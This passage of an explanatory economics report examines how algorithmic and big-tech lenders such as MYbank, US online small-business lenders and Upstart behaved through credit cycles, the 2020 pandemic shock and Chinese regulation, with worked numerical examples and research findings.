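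Offline merchants borrowed more when local GDP rose, which the researchers attribute to demand, since a restaurant depends on nearby customers. Among firms that had both MYbank credit and unsecured bank credit, the elasticity to local GDP was 0.11 for MYbank credit and 0.16 for unsecured bank credit, a difference well within the margin of error. Secured bank credit did not follow local GDP. Azariadis found a similar pattern in the debts of large US firms. So MYbank's lending was steadier than bank lending when house prices moved, but there is little sign that it was steadier when local GDP did.

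### What a local comparison misses

The most serious limitation is that subtracting the monthly averages removes every nationwide swing in credit, which is most of what people mean by a credit cycle. The subtraction is still a sound way to compare cities.

Suppose a national slump cuts sales everywhere, and house prices fall by 5% in one city and 15% in another. Each lender responds as follows.

| | House prices | MYbank credit | Secured bank credit |
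|---|---|---|---|
| City A | −5% | −30% | −3% |
| City B | −15% | −30% | −9% |

The regression uses the 10-point difference in house prices between the cities. MYbank credit fell equally in both, so its elasticity is zero. Secured bank credit fell 6 points more in City B, so its elasticity is 0.6. These elasticities are close to the researchers' estimates, even though MYbank's lending shrank far more than secured bank lending in this example.

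The problem is worse for MYbank than for a lender with many local branches because MYbank has a single scoring system and raises its money centrally. If it retrained the model on bad loans or lost a funding partner, lending would change in every city at once, and the monthly averages would absorb the whole change.

The data, which run from January 2017 to April 2019, also include no recession or general fall in sales in China, so they can't show how the model would respond to one. If all merchants' sales fell by 20% and MYbank's lending responded only as the estimates for the average borrower imply, it would drop by about 1%. This suggests that falling sales and falling credit would reinforce each other only weakly. But the estimates come from months when one firm's sales fell while most others' did not, and a lender has more reason to cut credit when all firms' sales fall.

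Thorsten Beck, an economist who discussed *Data vs collateral*, asked whether big tech lenders are themselves less procyclical or just have borrowers whose sales are. A seller of cheap household goods, for example, may do well in a downturn. If MYbank's customers were mostly in steady trades, the same method would produce much larger swings in lending to builders or hotels. Beck also asked whether the results carry over to countries other than China.

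#### Firms that drop out

Jiang pointed out that the regressions include only firms that received credit. The regressions therefore measure how much a borrower gets but leave out the earlier decision to lend or refuse, which she considers more informative about supply. If 100 merchants each have 10,000 yuan of credit and MYbank cuts off 20 of them, total lending falls by 20%. The other 80 still have 10,000 yuan each, so a regression on their balances shows no change.

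The sample makes this harder to detect because it includes only firms with transactions in every month. It leaves out firms that closed or stopped using Alipay, whose credit was most at risk.

#### Borrowers with no bank loan to replace

The claim that big tech credit weakens the financial accelerator assumes that it replaces lending against property. Jiang noted that the researchers did not test this. They did not show whether MYbank lent to firms that could have borrowed against collateral instead or to firms that banks had turned away for lack of it.

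Liu and colleagues found that, among MYbank borrowers whose credit reports they could see, 81% had taken their first business loan from MYbank, and 91% their first unsecured business loan. Those without reports probably had even less access to banks. So most borrowers had little secured lending to replace, and the fall in the elasticity from 0.57 to zero overstates how much MYbank calmed the credit cycle. Its loans may have steadied these firms in another way. Liu and colleagues cite work by Chen, Huang and others, who found that MYbank credit made firms' daily sales less volatile in the three months after approval.

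Other lenders also react. Hu, Chen and Dong found that a Chinese company that lends against cars raised its lending standards, but not its interest rates, when a big tech lender entered its market. This fits the model of Fishman and colleagues, in which the borrowers that one lender rejects make the pool worse for the rest. A study of MYbank's own loans can't measure such effects, which could offset some of the credit MYbank adds.

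#### Who ran the study

Two of the five researchers behind *Data vs collateral*, Zhenhua Li and Shu Chen, worked for Ant. The others declared no financial interest in the research. The raw data stayed at Ant's headquarters, where the team ran the regressions. The paper states that Ant did not influence its content. Ant had an obvious interest in the results and outsiders can't easily rerun the analysis, but there is no sign that the results are wrong. Liu and colleagues used data from Bank X, so their work is a partly independent check, though Ant's research institute helped arrange access.

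### Lending through early 2020

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing MYbank in a recession. Their sample included over 855,000 loans made through the joint programme between August 2019 and December 2020, as well as loans from Bank X's own programmes. They compared loans made in January 2020, just before the pandemic hit China's economy, with loans made in February and March, and counted how many became at least 30 days overdue.

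The overdue rate rose less for MYbank's loans than for Bank X's regular loans, even among loans in the same city, industry and month. MYbank's new loans through the programme grew steadily throughout the period, so a cut in lending does not explain the difference. Bank X's regular lending dropped sharply in February, partly because of the New Year holiday. In March, MYbank's new lending was above its January level and Bank X's regular lending was slightly below its own.

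This is the best evidence that lending based on sales need not collapse when many firms' sales fall at once, but it covers only one short episode. The joint programme had started just six months earlier and was expanding, and its growth could hide cuts to individual merchants' limits. The government was also encouraging banks to give business owners more time to repay, so lenders faced fewer losses in those months than they would in a long recession.

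Other Chinese online lenders held up less well. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Bao and Huang, who found that delinquencies on fintech consumer loans in China tripled after the pandemic began, while those at banks did not change significantly. The contrast with MYbank suggests that its advantage may come partly from its platform and not only from its model.

### Prediction or enforcement

MYbank may have low losses because it is good at predicting who will repay, or because borrowers have strong reasons to repay. Jiang suggested testing the two explanations separately, and cited research by Dai, Han and others on a fintech lender that used borrowers' digital footprints to collect unsecured debts.

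In Kiyotaki and Moore's model, the price of land sets the borrowing limit. A platform can instead enforce repayment by threatening to exclude borrowers who default. Suppose a seller earns 1,000 yuan a month on the platform, expects to trade there for two more years, and would earn nothing elsewhere. She would lose 24,000 yuan if she were excluded, so she has reason to repay any smaller debt. If a slump cuts her expected earnings to 300 yuan a month, she has reason to repay only debts below 7,200 yuan. The borrowing limit therefore depends heavily on expected sales rather than on property prices, and it falls for all sellers at once in a recession.

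The available evidence can't separate good screening from borrowers' fear of exclusion. Liu and colleagues found that 4.2% of loans to borrowers who had never repaid a MYbank loan fell behind, against 1.2% of loans to those who had. MYbank may have been learning who was reliable, or borrowers with a record may have had more to lose. In Bank X's regular programme, borrowers who used up their limits were more likely to fall behind later, but MYbank borrowers who did so were not. Either explanation could produce this difference.

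Liu and colleagues also point to the loans' interest rates and length. MYbank charged an average of 14.6% a year on unsecured loans, against 8.5% in Bank X's regular programme. The high rate attracts borrowers who need money briefly, and on average they repaid after 46% of the agreed term. A lender that is repaid this quickly has less money at risk when the economy weakens. It can also reduce its lending faster, because it only has to stop making new loans.

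Comparing online and offline borrowers does not show whether better data or stronger enforcement explains MYbank's record either. MYbank has richer data on Taobao sellers and also a stronger threat against them if they default, so both explanations predict the same difference. The threat is weaker for most of MYbank's current borrowers, because a shop that takes Alipay through a QR code can ask customers to pay another way. Fintech lenders that buy payment data but own no marketplace would get the predictions without the enforcement, so MYbank's record may be too favourable a guide to how their loans would perform.

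### Regulation after 2020

Much of the money behind Ant's lending came from banks. According to The Economist's *Regulators spoil Ant’s party less than 48 hours before it starts trading*, other firms held 98% of the credit that Ant originated, and Ant earned a fee for arranging it. On 2 November 2020, days before Ant was due to list its shares, regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with banks, and the listing did not go ahead.

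Regulators gave several reasons. Guo Wuping, who led consumer protection at the banking regulator, argued in remarks reported in Global Times' *Ant Group’s Shanghai IPO put on hold* that fintech firms rely more on behavioural data such as shopping and deliveries, which makes it hard for them to judge creditworthiness. The evidence on default prediction from Chinese lenders doesn't support this as a general claim. Guo also worried that consumers would fall into debt, which is a separate concern.

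The regulator confirmed the 30% minimum in early 2021, effective January 2022, according to Bloomberg's *China Imposes Further Caps on Online Lending Amid Clampdown*. It also capped each bank's joint lending with internet platforms at half of the bank's outstanding loans, and with any one platform at 25% of its core capital.

The funding rule gives the platform more reason to lend carefully. If losses fall in proportion to funding, a platform that funds 2% of a loan of 100 loses 0.1 when 5 goes unpaid, while one that funds 30% loses 1.5. The rule therefore discourages the careless screening that Rajan and colleagues found among subprime lenders. But it also ties the volume of lending more closely to the platform's own funds, which shrink when loans go bad. MYbank has fewer ways than most banks to replace them, because regulations limit the deposits it can collect online and bar it from selling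 asset-backed securities in the interbank market.

Caixin Global's *Smaller Chinese Banks' Dilemma as Lucrative Internet Partnerships Evaporate* (2021) reports that regulators also cut the direct links through which platforms shared customers' credit information with banks, because they worried that banks were handing risk control to lightly regulated technology companies. Many smaller banks lost a profitable business. Some turned to lending to small firms or building their own online platforms, but analysts told Caixin that these banks lacked the technology and staff.

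In these cases a policy decision changed the amount of lending, although neither the merchants' sales nor the model's predictions had changed. A forecaster who looked only at MYbank's scoring system would have missed the largest disturbance in the market.

In October 2025, regulators issued a second round of rules, which capped the total cost of online loans at 24% a year. Caixin Global's *Beijing Tightens Grip on Consumer Loans With Tougher Rate Caps* (2026) reports that lending by X Financial, a listed loan platform, fell sharply in the second half of 2025. Smaller platforms have begun to leave the market while leaders such as Ant have held up, according to Caixin Global's *China's Online Lending Crackdown Accelerates Industry Shakeout* (2026). These rules mainly target consumer credit and should affect MYbank's business loans less. In the data from 2019 and 2020, MYbank's rates ranged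 from 4.4% to 21.6%, all below the cap.

MYbank remains large, with total assets of 504.6 billion yuan at the end of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Gap in China’s Private Bank Performance Widens as WeBank Dominates Profits*. The bank launched an AI agent for small firms in September 2026 and now uses AI in risk control, loan review and approval, according to Yicai Global's *China’s MYbank Launches AI Agent to Benefit Small Enterprise Customers* (2026). The house-price elasticities from 2017 to 2019 therefore describe an earlier version of the lender, which operated under looser rules on funding and data.

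## Online lending in the pandemic shock of 2020

In March 2020, most online lenders to small firms in the United States cut back sharply or stopped lending, just as more firms were asking for loans. MYbank, by contrast, kept lending to Chinese merchants in early 2020. The US pullback is the clearest case of automated lenders withdrawing credit in a downturn. The lenders may have run out of money to lend, or they may have stopped trusting their models, and the two explanations have different implications for the next recession.

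### Applications and offers on one platform

*Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) uses daily records from a US platform that connects small firms with dozens of online lenders. The platform neither lends nor sets prices. A business owner answers some questions, uploads documents such as the last three months' bank statements, and says how much she wants to borrow. The platform forwards the application to the lenders whose criteria it meets, 5.5 on average, and each lender decides whether to make an offer. About 10% of US fintech lending to small firms went through the platform in 2019, according to an earlier draft of the paper, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021, revised 2022).

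The loans are short and expensive. In March 2019, the average offer was about $43,000 over 11 months at an annual rate of 95%. Lenders take no collateral, though owners usually guarantee the loan personally.

The platform records applications and offers separately, so researchers can distinguish credit supply from credit demand, which they could not do with MYbank's loan balances.

| | March 2019 | 1–14 March 2020 | 15–31 March 2020 |
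|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 3,157 | 2,667 | 4,803 |
| Owner's average credit score | 652 | 657 | 680 |
| Average annual sales | $784,000 | $905,000 | $1,133,000 |
| Average bank balance | $18,100 | $21,000 | $29,700 |
| Applicants with at least one offer | 47% | 44% | 18% |

Applications peaked at more than twice their pre-pandemic level, and the firms applying looked stronger than usual. Offers peaked in mid-March at just over 500 a day, then fell to less than a tenth of that by the end of the month. An applicant's chance of getting at least one offer fell from 48% at the start of March to 14% in the last week. For applicants with the same credit score, sales and bank balance, it fell even more, by about 39 percentage points.

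Ben-David and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the drop. The typical lender still replied within a day, so lenders were not swamped. Government aid came too late to explain most of it. Offers per applicant began to fall in the second week of March, before the White House first proposed $500 billion for small businesses on 17 March and President Trump signed the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) into law on 27 March. Only four of the platform's lenders switched to making PPP loans. To check whether lenders had left the platform but carried on elsewhere, the researchers looked up old versions of the 30 most active lenders' websites. Nine had announced that they had stopped lending, and most of the others gave no clear answer.

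Online personal lending also fell, but by less. In the last week of March, seven of the largest lenders made 47% fewer loans than in an average week of January and February. That figure excludes the many loans these lenders date to the last day of the month. With those loans included, March lending was 8% lower than a year earlier and about a third lower than growth earlier in 2020 had suggested.

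### How an online lender runs out of money

Banks tend to receive extra deposits in a crisis, while online lenders depend on investors and credit lines for funding. An online lender that keeps its loans usually pledges them as collateral for its credit line.

A bank might finance an online lender up to 85% of the value of its loans, counting only loans on which borrowers are up to date. If the lender has loans of 100 and borrowers are behind on 8 of them, it can borrow 78. If borrowers fall behind on 22, the limit drops to 66, and a lender that had borrowed the full 78 must pay back 12 before it can make new loans. This is the collateral limit from Kiyotaki and Moore's model, applied to the lender instead of the borrower. A shopkeeper can borrow from the online lender without collateral, but the lender pledges the shopkeeper's loan to the bank, and that loan loses value when shops close.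 Lending without collateral therefore does not remove the financial accelerator if the lender's own funding depends on collateral.

New investors could fill the gap, but the lender's existing debts deter them. If its loans are now worth 70 and it owes 78, the first 8 that new shareholders invest only covers existing creditors' losses.

Online lenders to small firms see missed payments quickly because many of their borrowers repay daily or weekly. On Deck, then the only listed US company specialising in this kind of lending, reported that 7.6% of its loans were non-paying at the end of 2019 and 22% at the end of March 2020. The increase came from loans that were one to fourteen days late.

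Securitisation can fail just as fast. A trust buys loans with investors' money and uses the repayments to buy more. If the quality of its loans falls below a set level, it must pass the repayments to investors instead, and the lender loses its buyer. Six trusts that held small-business loans had reached this point by June 2020. Kabbage, another large online lender, raised $700 million in 2019 by selling investors notes in several classes. The price of the second-safest class fell from slightly above its issue price of 100 at the start of March to about 6 on 3 April, then recovered to 90 by mid-July. Hardly anyone traded the notes in those weeks, so the lowest prices may reflect one or two desperate sellers, but a lender could not have sold new notes in such a market.

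### How a lender stops trusting its model

A lender with plenty of money might also have stopped lending. An owner who applied in late March sent statements that mostly covered December to February, before customers stayed away. A default model could therefore have given similar scores to a florist with no more weddings to supply and an online grocer with record orders.

Suppose a lender breaks even when 20% of its borrowers default. Normally, 100 business owners with a certain score apply, and 10 of them would default. The pandemic brings in another 100 who have the same score but have lost their customers, and 60 of them would default. The default rate across all 200 would be 35%. If the lender can't tell the two groups apart, it would lose money by lending to them, so it rejects everyone, including the 100 it would normally have accepted. A higher interest rate may not help, because the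 owners most willing to accept it are those who doubt they will repay.

The head of Fundera, an online marketplace for small-business loans, told the *Wall Street Journal* at the time that "there is no model that can predict today" whether a loan would be repaid. The default models in Kiefer and Mayock's mortgage tests were wrong in a similar way, but researchers found those errors afterwards. In March 2020, lenders would have had to act on the suspicion that their models were wrong before they had any loan outcomes.

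On this explanation, the people who ran or funded the lenders decided to stop lending, and the models did not cause the withdrawal directly. The models' inputs had hardly changed, and the typical lender kept approving applicants at about its usual rate until the day it stopped.

### Can the evidence separate the two?

Ben-David and colleagues shifted their emphasis between versions of their paper, all using data from the same platform. In the first draft, *Why Did Small Business Fintech Lending Dry Up During March 2020?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021), they favoured the funding explanation but allowed that distrust of the models could have played a part. In the May 2022 version, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2022), they argued most strongly for the funding explanation. In the published article, they instead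 attribute the halt to lenders' fear that their models no longer fitted, "likely due to the heightened risk of model miscalibration".

The drafts mainly tested the funding explanation against the alternative that lenders still trusted their judgement and adjusted to each applicant's new risk. Such lenders would have raised prices, moved towards safer borrowers and turned away firms in the worst-hit places. The actual lenders did little of this. Interest rates on offers rose by about 4 percentage points in the last week of March, only 5% of their usual level. Neither a lockdown in the applicant's state nor the share of people staying at home in the county had a significant effect on the rate, length or size of the loans offered.

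Credit also did not shift toward applicants with high scores. Ben-David and colleagues used January's decisions to predict who would normally get an offer, and found that the chance of an offer fell by a similar proportion for applicants who were likely and unlikely to get one. Exposure to the pandemic accounts for a small part of the total fall. Restaurants' chances fell about 18 percentage points more than the comparison group's, and a state lockdown lowered the chance of an offer by about 5 percentage points.

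| Finding | Lender reprices each loan | Lender is short of money | Lender distrusts its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders stop suddenly | Unexpected | Expected | Expected |
| Loan terms hardly change | Unexpected | Expected | Expected |
| No shift to high-score applicants | Unexpected | Expected | Expected |
| Lenders with the riskiest borrowers mostly stop first | Possible | Expected | Possible |
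| Prices of lenders' securities collapse | Possible | Expected | Possible |

The findings therefore rule out careful repricing as the main cause, but they don't show whether lenders lacked funding or lost trust in their models. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 revision that a lender that suddenly stops trusting its model looks exactly like one that cannot fund new loans.

The drafts' best test compares how different lenders answered the same application, so differences between applicants cannot explain the results. In January and February, lenders that usually served riskier borrowers were more likely than other lenders to make an offer to a given applicant. After 12 March, that difference disappeared. The drafts conclude that the riskier lenders had run short of money because their existing loans had gone bad first, while safer lenders could still lend.

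This test is suggestive, but two things weaken it. The riskier lenders stopped being more willing to lend than the safer ones, but the safer ones did not clearly overtake them. Riskier lenders also had more reason to doubt their models, since a shop with two weeks' cash is harder to judge in a lockdown than one with six months' cash. Ben-David and colleagues concede in their May 2022 draft that these lenders may have become more cautious for other reasons, which they could not rule out without data on lenders' finances. Almost all of the lenders were private companies and published no such data.

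The few lenders that explained why they cut back cited funding more often than borrower risk. Kabbage told Bloomberg that it had cut credit lines and put staff on leave to conserve cash. On Deck's managers gave investors both reasons, saying that the surge in applications was riskier, so they had tightened standards and stopped lending to some industries, and that funding had become their top priority. The timing is slight evidence against the idea that lenders stopped because they had run out of cash. Many stopped soon after 17 March, when few of their borrowers can have missed more than a handful of payments, so they were probably saving cash for the trouble ahead.

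The two causes also reinforce each other. Investors value a pool of loans partly by the lender's scores, so if they don't trust the scores, they don't know what to pay for the loans. A lender with good funding might have stopped lending a little later or for a shorter time, but these data are not enough to tell. Finding out would require a record of each lender's cash and unused credit lines in mid-March. If lenders with ample money stopped as early as the rest, distrust would be the better explanation.

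### Car loans

Khoei's (2025) study of car loans, *When Models Fail*, comes closer to isolating the model's effect. It compares loans approved by software with loans approved by human underwriters at the same lender, so a shortage of funds at the lender can't explain the difference. The data come from the loan-by-loan reports that US rules require for securitised car loans, and cover 12 lenders owned by car makers and 11 others, according to Khoei's poster (2026).

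Lenders usually send different kinds of borrowers to software and to people, so simply comparing defaults on the loans each approved would be biased. Khoei compared borrowers just above and just below the points where a lender's use of software jumps. For example, a lender might automate many more decisions once a credit score reaches 700. Borrowers with scores of 698 and 702 are nearly identical, but software is much more likely to have approved the one with 702. Any difference in their defaults probably comes from how the lender made the decision.

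Before the pandemic, loans on either side of these points defaulted at about the same rate. Among loans made after it began, the automated ones defaulted more often than the others. Lenders that automated every decision also did worse than those that used both methods, mainly on borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value.

Human underwriters seem to have responded by lending less. Their loans became smaller and shorter than the automated ones, and covered a smaller share of the car's price. Khoei suggests that they also discounted credit scores that looked too good and watched for industries where layoffs were coming. Automated underwriting therefore dampened the contraction in this market by keeping credit looser than human underwriters did. Lenders lost more to defaults as a result, though they charged higher rates on automated loans to offset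 some of the losses.

The main test covers only borrowers near the jumps, who had fairly high scores. The higher interest rates on automated loans may themselves have caused some of the defaults. The result is still notable because software had looked clearly better in calm conditions. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2024), a randomised experiment in car lending, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. Once the pandemic began, lenders that used both methods sent only slightly more applications to human underwriters, because they had too few of them and could not hire quickly.

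### What banks did

Ben-David and colleagues contrast the online lenders with banks, which kept lending. They suggest that banks knew their borrowers and so could judge them better in unusual conditions. The evidence for this contrast is good for small banks and mixed for large ones. Part of it is an index of loan acceptance rates from Biz2Credit, another lending marketplace, based on 1,000 applications.

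| Type of lender | Accepted in March 2019 | Accepted in March 2020 | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with assets over $10 billion | 27.3% | 15.4% | 44% |
| Small banks | 49.4% | 38.9% | 21% |
| Institutional lenders | 65.2% | 41.2% | 37% |
| Alternative lenders | 57.3% | 30.4% | 47% |

Large banks cut their acceptance rate by nearly as much as alternative lenders did. On the platform that Ben-David and colleagues studied, the share of applicants with an offer fell by a similar 43% between the same two months. Small banks, which rely most on personal knowledge of their customers, changed theirs least. This fits the argument about soft information, and it suggests that a large bank's scoring process has something in common with a fintech's.

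A wider survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that banks' approval rates did not change in the first quarter of 2020, and that their small-business lending was higher than a year earlier. However, two of those three months came before the shock. About a fifth of the banks reported that firms drew more on existing credit lines, which requires no new lending decision.

Bank lending from April onwards reveals little about how banks judged risk. The US government guaranteed PPP loans and forgave them if firms spent the money mainly on wages, so banks risked almost nothing by making them. The British government guaranteed 100% of each Bounce Back Loan, and banks made these loans without assessing borrowers' creditworthiness.

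Guarantees revived online lenders as well. Kabbage paused its ordinary lending on 29 March, and by 8 May it had processed $3.5 billion of PPP loans, more than the $2.8 billion it had lent in all of 2019. It had the software and customers throughout, but the guarantee removed the need for a trustworthy model and made the loans much easier to finance, so Kabbage's recovery fits either explanation for the pause.

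### Chinese consumer lenders that kept going

Some automated lenders increased lending. *Shadow Banking in a Crisis* (Bao and Huang, 2021) uses loan records from three leading Chinese fintech lenders and one state-owned bank, covering July 2019 to June 2020. New credit surged at both the fintechs and the bank after the outbreak in January 2020, and it rose more at the fintechs.

The fintechs and the bank also lent to different people. The bank lent mostly to its existing customers, and its share of new borrowers fell. At the fintechs, the share of new borrowers rose, and so did the share of low-income people among them. The fintechs were also more likely to lend to people who were short of credit or lived in places with more infections. For the first few months, then, the fintechs expanded credit in a slump and directed it to the people who most needed it.

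Before the outbreak, 2% to 5% of borrowers were behind on their loans at both kinds of lender. Five months later, the rate was above 20% at the fintechs and still 4% at the bank. Bao and Huang found that neither first-time borrowers nor the severity of the local outbreak fully explained the increase. According to Khoei, the comparison centres on loans made before the pandemic, so borrowers were also falling behind on the fintechs' older loans.

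Bao and Huang found two likely reasons. People who owed money to both a bank and a fintech paid the bank first, so the fintech bore more of the loss when a household ran short of money. Also, the interest rate on a loan had been a good predictor of whether the borrower would fall behind, but at the fintechs it stopped being one after the outbreak. Lenders set that rate according to how risky they think the borrower is, so the fintechs were no longer ranking borrowers accurately by risk. In most of the tests on loans from other years, the models still ranked borrowers accurately and only mispredicted the level of defaults.

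The Chinese case shows that relying on models doesn't force a lender to stop lending in a crisis, and that continuing to lend can cost it a great deal. The study's data end in June 2020, so they can't show whether the expansion lasted. A lender with a fifth of its borrowers behind on payments may have to cut back later. The data also cover only three leading companies, which may have had steadier funding than smaller ones.

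### Models at British banks

In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) report that about 35% of the banks said their models performed worse. They attribute this to sudden changes in unemployment and in mortgage forbearance, which lets borrowers postpone payments. Banks had to recalibrate both their traditional and machine learning models.

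The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) draws on answers from 26 banks, so 35% is about nine, but the 26 held around 88% of UK bank assets. The survey asked whether the effect on models was small or large, but not how much worse they had become or how much this mattered to the bank. It also covered models for jobs such as detecting fraud and answering customers, so the 35% figure does not measure failures in underwriting. Half the banks expected machine learning to become more important to them because of the pandemic, and none expected it to become less so.

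Most of these banks could recalibrate their models while they kept operating, because deposits and guarantees kept money available. A US online lender in March had no such support. The survey can't prove that this explains the difference in outcomes, but it suggests that a model can get worse without halting lending.

### A sudden shock and an ordinary recession

In most recessions, sales weaken over several months. Three months of bank statements would show a firm's trouble developing, and a lender with 11-month loans would see missed payments in time to adjust its cutoff or retrain its model. Lenders would have more chance to reprice and ration credit gradually, which they largely failed to do in March 2020. The total loss of trust in default models therefore seems specific to events without precedent in the data. The March shutdown offers little evidence of how far lenders would tighten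 in a slower downturn, which depends on their training data and cutoffs.

The funding problem is more likely to recur. Any recession lowers the value of a lender's existing loans, and investors in subprime mortgages withdrew in 2007 without a pandemic. Some time after the 2020 shock, investors also retreated from Upstart, which sells most of its personal loans, even though there was no lockdown. Markets recovered unusually fast in 2020, helped by huge public support. In a long recession with less support, lenders that depend on investors might stop lending for longer, even if they stopped more slowly.

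Government aid also makes it impossible to tell how soon online lenders would have returned on their own. Digital lending in the United States fell from $16 billion in the last quarter of 2019 to $4 billion in the second quarter of 2020, and of 16 online small-business lenders, only six were still making loans in the third quarter. By then PPP loans had removed much of the demand for expensive private loans. Nobody can tell whether stopping was a mistake either, because lenders have no repayment records for the firms they turned away. The 22% of On Deck's loans that were not being repaid suggest that caution was reasonable.

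The pandemic may also distort lending decisions in the next recession. Many US borrowers who paused their payments kept clean credit records, and aid kept many others from defaulting, so the data from 2020 combine mass unemployment with many loans that look sound. A lender that adds the 2020 data to its training set to include a downturn could end up with a model that underestimates the risk of default in a recession.

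## Upstart's adjustment of its model to the economy

Upstart is a US online marketplace for consumer loans, mainly personal loans without collateral. More than 100 banks and credit unions use its machine learning models to decide whom to lend to and at what rate. They keep some of the loans and investors buy most of the others, so they and the investors bear most of the losses when the models are wrong. Upstart earns most of its revenue from fees, which brought in $259 million of the $277 million it reported for the third quarter of 2025 (Upstart, 2025).

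Upstart grew quickly in 2021, while pandemic aid was helping people keep up their payments. When aid ended and prices rose, its loans did worse than its models had predicted, and many of its funders withdrew. Upstart then rebuilt its models to produce point-in-time estimates, which follow the economy closely. It also publishes a monthly index that shows roughly how much current conditions are raising or lowering those estimates.

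### How the index works

Upstart (2026) calculates its macro index by adding calendar time as a variable to a default model, alongside thousands of facts about borrowers and loans. It can then use the model to predict defaults for the same group of borrowers at different dates. Because the borrowers don't change, Upstart attributes any difference in the predictions to the economy.

Suppose the model predicts 400 defaults among 10,000 borrowers under average conditions and 612 when the date is set to October 2026. The index is 612 divided by 400, or 1.53, which is the value Upstart published on 3 November 2026. It means the economy is making defaults 53% more common than in a period Upstart considers normal.

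Upstart's borrowers usually default three to five months after they first miss a payment. The model predicts how borrowers move between stages of lateness each month, which allows an earlier estimate of defaults. Suppose that in a normal month 10 in every 1,000 borrowers who are up to date miss a payment, and 4 of those 10 go on to default. If 13 miss a payment one month, the lender can expect 5.2 defaults instead of 4 and immediately raise its estimate by 30%.

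To correct most of the error in their LendingClub predictions, Shoeibi and colleagues needed a default rate that no lender would have known in time. Upstart tries to estimate a similar correction from the first missed payments.

The calendar variable picks up any change over time that the other inputs miss. If Upstart's advertising started to attract borrowers who were riskier in ways its data did not capture, the index could rise even though the economy had not changed. Upstart says its thousands of variables control for such changes, but outsiders cannot check this. Upstart also warns that it may revise past values of the index and that the index may not apply to other lenders' borrowers.

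The baseline is also a judgement. The index has been above 1.0 since early 2022 (Upstart, 2026), and an average that defaults have exceeded for more than four years may be too low. The effect on the credit cycle depends on how the index changes rather than on its level, because a higher baseline would come with a lower index and leave lending decisions unchanged. For example, a long-run loss rate of 4% and an index of 1.53 give an estimated loss rate of 6.1%, as do a long-run rate of 4.8% and an index of 1.275.

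### From the index to a loan

To see how a change in the index affects applicants, suppose a lender needs 8% a year to cover its funding, costs and profit. It sets each applicant's interest rate at 8% plus the expected yearly loss, and refuses anyone whose rate would exceed 36%. The example is invented and leaves out details such as the timing of losses. The last column uses 1.68, the highest value the index has reached.

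| Borrower's long-run loss rate | Interest rate at index 1.00 | At index 1.53 | At index 1.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12.0% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 23.3% | 24.8% |
| 18% | 26.0% | 35.5% | Refused |
| 24% | 32.0% | Refused | Refused |

When the index rises from 1.00 to 1.53 and borrowers' own records stay the same, the safest borrower pays about 2 percentage points more and may decide not to borrow. The riskiest borrower gets no loan, because the highest long-run loss rate the lender accepts falls from 28% to about 18%.

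The adjustment differs between groups of borrowers. In November 2025, Upstart's finance chief, Sanjay Datta, told investors that the index was about 1.2 or 1.3 for subprime borrowers and "quite a bit higher" for people with credit scores in the low to mid 700s.

### The boom of 2021 and what followed

In the last quarter of 2021, lenders made about $4 billion of loans through Upstart, and 24% of the people who asked for a rate took out a loan, a share Upstart calls the conversion rate. Both figures had fallen sharply a year later.

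| Quarter | Value of loans | Number of loans | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | about $4 billion | | 24% |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | $1.5 billion | 154,478 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | $1.3 billion | 129,664 | 11.6% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $1.6 billion | 188,149 | 16.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.9 billion | 428,056 | 20.6% |

Upstart blamed the 62% fall in late 2022 on "continued funding challenges". According to its account of the year, Dave Girouard, then its chief executive, told investors that the withdrawal of government stimulus had hurt borrowers and that lenders had cut back or paused. As in March 2020, it is hard to separate the effect of the model from the effect of funding, because investors who demand a higher return can lower the conversion rate even if the model's predictions stay the same.

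The index roughly measures how wrong the earlier predictions were. It rose above 1.0 in early 2022 and peaked at 1.68 in 2024, so a three-year loan made at the end of 2021 and priced for average conditions would have spent almost its whole life in worse ones. At the peak, similar borrowers were defaulting at a rate 68% higher than the price allowed for. Upstart calculated these values afterward, so they are its own estimate of its past errors.

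Faster calibration would not necessarily have prevented those losses. Suppose the index was 0.8 in 2021, because aid was keeping defaults unusually low, and then rose to 1.5. A lender that used the long-run average would have priced a borrower with long-run losses of 4% at 4% and lost 6%, which is 50% more than it expected. A lender that followed the index would have priced the same borrower at 3.2%, so its losses would have been almost 90% higher than expected. It would also have accepted riskier applicants, because its limit on long-run losses rises when the index falls.

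An estimate of current economic conditions corrects for stale training data, but repayment of a loan lasting several years also depends on future conditions. Upstart says that it can't accurately forecast the economy, and that defaults are typically higher than expected when its macroeconomic index rises after a loan is made and lower when the index falls. Point-in-time underwriting is therefore most lenient at the end of a good period, when a lender most needs to be careful.

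The same reasoning applies to the good results Upstart reported later. Loans made when the index was 1.68 and repaid when it was around 1.5 would have about 11% fewer defaults than predicted, even if the model had not improved. Managers said in late 2025 that loans were performing on target or better, which may have been partly because conditions had eased since the 2024 peak.

### How lending recovered

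Lending picked up in 2024 even though the index peaked that year, so the economy can't have been the only thing holding lending down. Funding was also returning. After 2022, Girouard called funding a "strategic supply chain" and looked for investors who would commit money for longer. Upstart signed its first such agreement in 2023 and had ten active partners by November 2025, when it claimed that no private credit partner had ever left.

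Upstart also widened its range of loans. By the third quarter of 2025, car loans, home equity loans and small loans made up almost 12% of the value of new lending. Lenders made almost as many loans that quarter as in the whole of 2023, when they made 437,659, according to Upstart. The number of loans overstates the recovery, though, because the average loan fell from roughly $10,000 in late 2023 to about $6,670.

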